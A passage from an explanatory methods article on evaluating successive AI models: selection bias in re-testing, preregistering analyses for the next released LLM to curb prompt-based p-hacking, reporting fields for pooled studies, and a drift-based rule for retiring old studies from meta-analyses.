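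$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%$$

which is better. With only one event among the easy scenarios, this figure is very uncertain, because the easy scenarios make up most of the total.

Testing a new model only on the cases that the old model failed can make the new model look better than it is. If a model has a 50% chance of misbehaving in each of 200 scenarios, it will misbehave in about 100 of them in a single run. Running the same model again on those 100 would produce about 50 cases of misbehaviour, so misbehaviour would appear to halve even though the model hadn't changed. Researchers should either rerun the old model on the same cases as the new one or choose the cases by a rule that ignores the old model's results.

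### Preregistering a test on the next model

Researchers can also commit to testing a model that does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify texts. The proposal aims to reduce p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. This is easy to do with a language model because a researcher can keep rewording the prompt. To prevent this, the researcher settles the method on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and then runs it on the first of those to be released.

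One test of the protocol used two questions with known answers: how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, which should be none, and whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two consecutive days, which should be true about half the time. The test covered 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A result counted as a false finding if the rate was at least three percentage points too high. A configuration that gave a false finding on one model did not give one on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diets (73%).

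Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. Of the seven configurations that had given a false finding on the last model before the team registered the experiment, six did not give one on the next model, Grok 4.20.

Chance could explain much of the diet result. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads in 31% of cases, so a configuration with no real bias that crossed the 53% threshold by luck would fail to cross it again about 69% of the time, even on a similar model. That is close to the observed 73%. The protocol still protects readers from lucky findings, but the experiment doesn't establish that the protection comes from changing the model. The commitment is essential either way, because four of the six models released after registration had at least one configuration that gave a false finding, and a researcher who waited for a new model but remained free to search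 could have found it.

The median wait for the next eligible model from any of four developers is 10.3 days. The release dates in the study imply a longer average wait, about 38 days, for the next OpenAI model.

The same design would be useful when the model itself is the subject, though Thomas and colleagues didn't have this use in mind. An analyst could register a forecast for the next generation, its interval, and the test that will check it. For the sixth tutor, a result of 0.45 would count against the regression line, which predicted 0.50 to 0.70, but would not count against the much wider prediction interval that ignored the order of the models. After several releases, readers would know how often each method's intervals had contained the result.

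### What a study should report

None of this works if later analysts can't tell what a study tested. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of the full texts of papers on models with a reasoning mode stated whether that mode was on. They propose a 13-item checklist, and Iacono has a similar one. The following fields matter most for pooling.

| Field | What to record | What a later analyst can do with it |
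|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Dated identifier, developer and means of access | Match the result to a release date and to other tests of the same model |
| Dates | First and last day of testing | Identify the version behind a name such as "ChatGPT" |
| Harness | Prompts, tools, reasoning setting and token budget | Separate changes in the model from changes in the test |
| Attempts | Number per case, how they were combined, and the result of each | Calculate success rates for a different number of attempts |
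| Judge | Exact version, instructions and error rates for each tested model | Correct the measured rate, or score the saved outputs again |
| Counts | Successes and cases for each condition and scenario, including zeros | Fit the counts directly and compare conditions within a model |

For trials with people, the last row should contain the number of participants, mean and standard deviation for each group. The researchers should also say how many people refused to take part and whether the control group used AI elsewhere.

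### When to retire an old study

An estimate of current effects needs a rule for discounting or excluding old studies. A drift model gradually reduces the weight of results as they age. Many living meta-analyses weight studies only by precision, and for these it is simpler to exclude studies older than a cut-off.

A fixed age limit would treat all outcomes alike. Iacono expects rankings and claims about what a model can do to age quickly, and findings about trust or classroom practice to age more slowly, although nobody has validated this classification. A better cut-off depends on how fast the outcome changes. Let $\delta$ be the smallest difference that would alter a decision, and $\omega$ the standard deviation of the drift per generation. After $g$ generations, the effect has more likely than not moved by more than $\delta$ if

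$$g > \left(\frac{\delta}{0.674\,\omega}\right)^2$$

Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its mean. With $\delta$ and $\omega$ both at 0.10, the limit is 2.2, so a study stays in the estimate for two further generations and leaves when the third arrives. With $\delta$ still at 0.10, a study stays for eight generations if the drift $\omega$ is 0.05, and leaves as soon as the first successor appears if the drift is 0.20. When effects follow a steady trend, the limit is $\delta$ divided by the change per generation.

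A re-test should override the formula. If the successor model's result differs from the old one by clearly less than $\delta$, the old study can stay in the pooled estimate. The analyst should fix both numbers before seeing new results, to avoid retiring studies because their findings are unwelcome. Retired studies should remain in the data set permanently, since estimates of trend and drift depend on them.

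A cut-off that kept only studies of technology from 2025 or 2026 would leave nine of the 37 studies in LLAMA LIMA, with 730 of the 6,061 participants. Their simple average effect is 0.96, compared with 0.43 for the other 28. But five of the nine were in primary education, compared with seven of the 28, and effects were generally larger at that level. The higher average may therefore reflect younger pupils as much as better models. An analyst who retires old studies should publish the estimate from all studies next to the current one, state how many participants each includes, and compare who they were.
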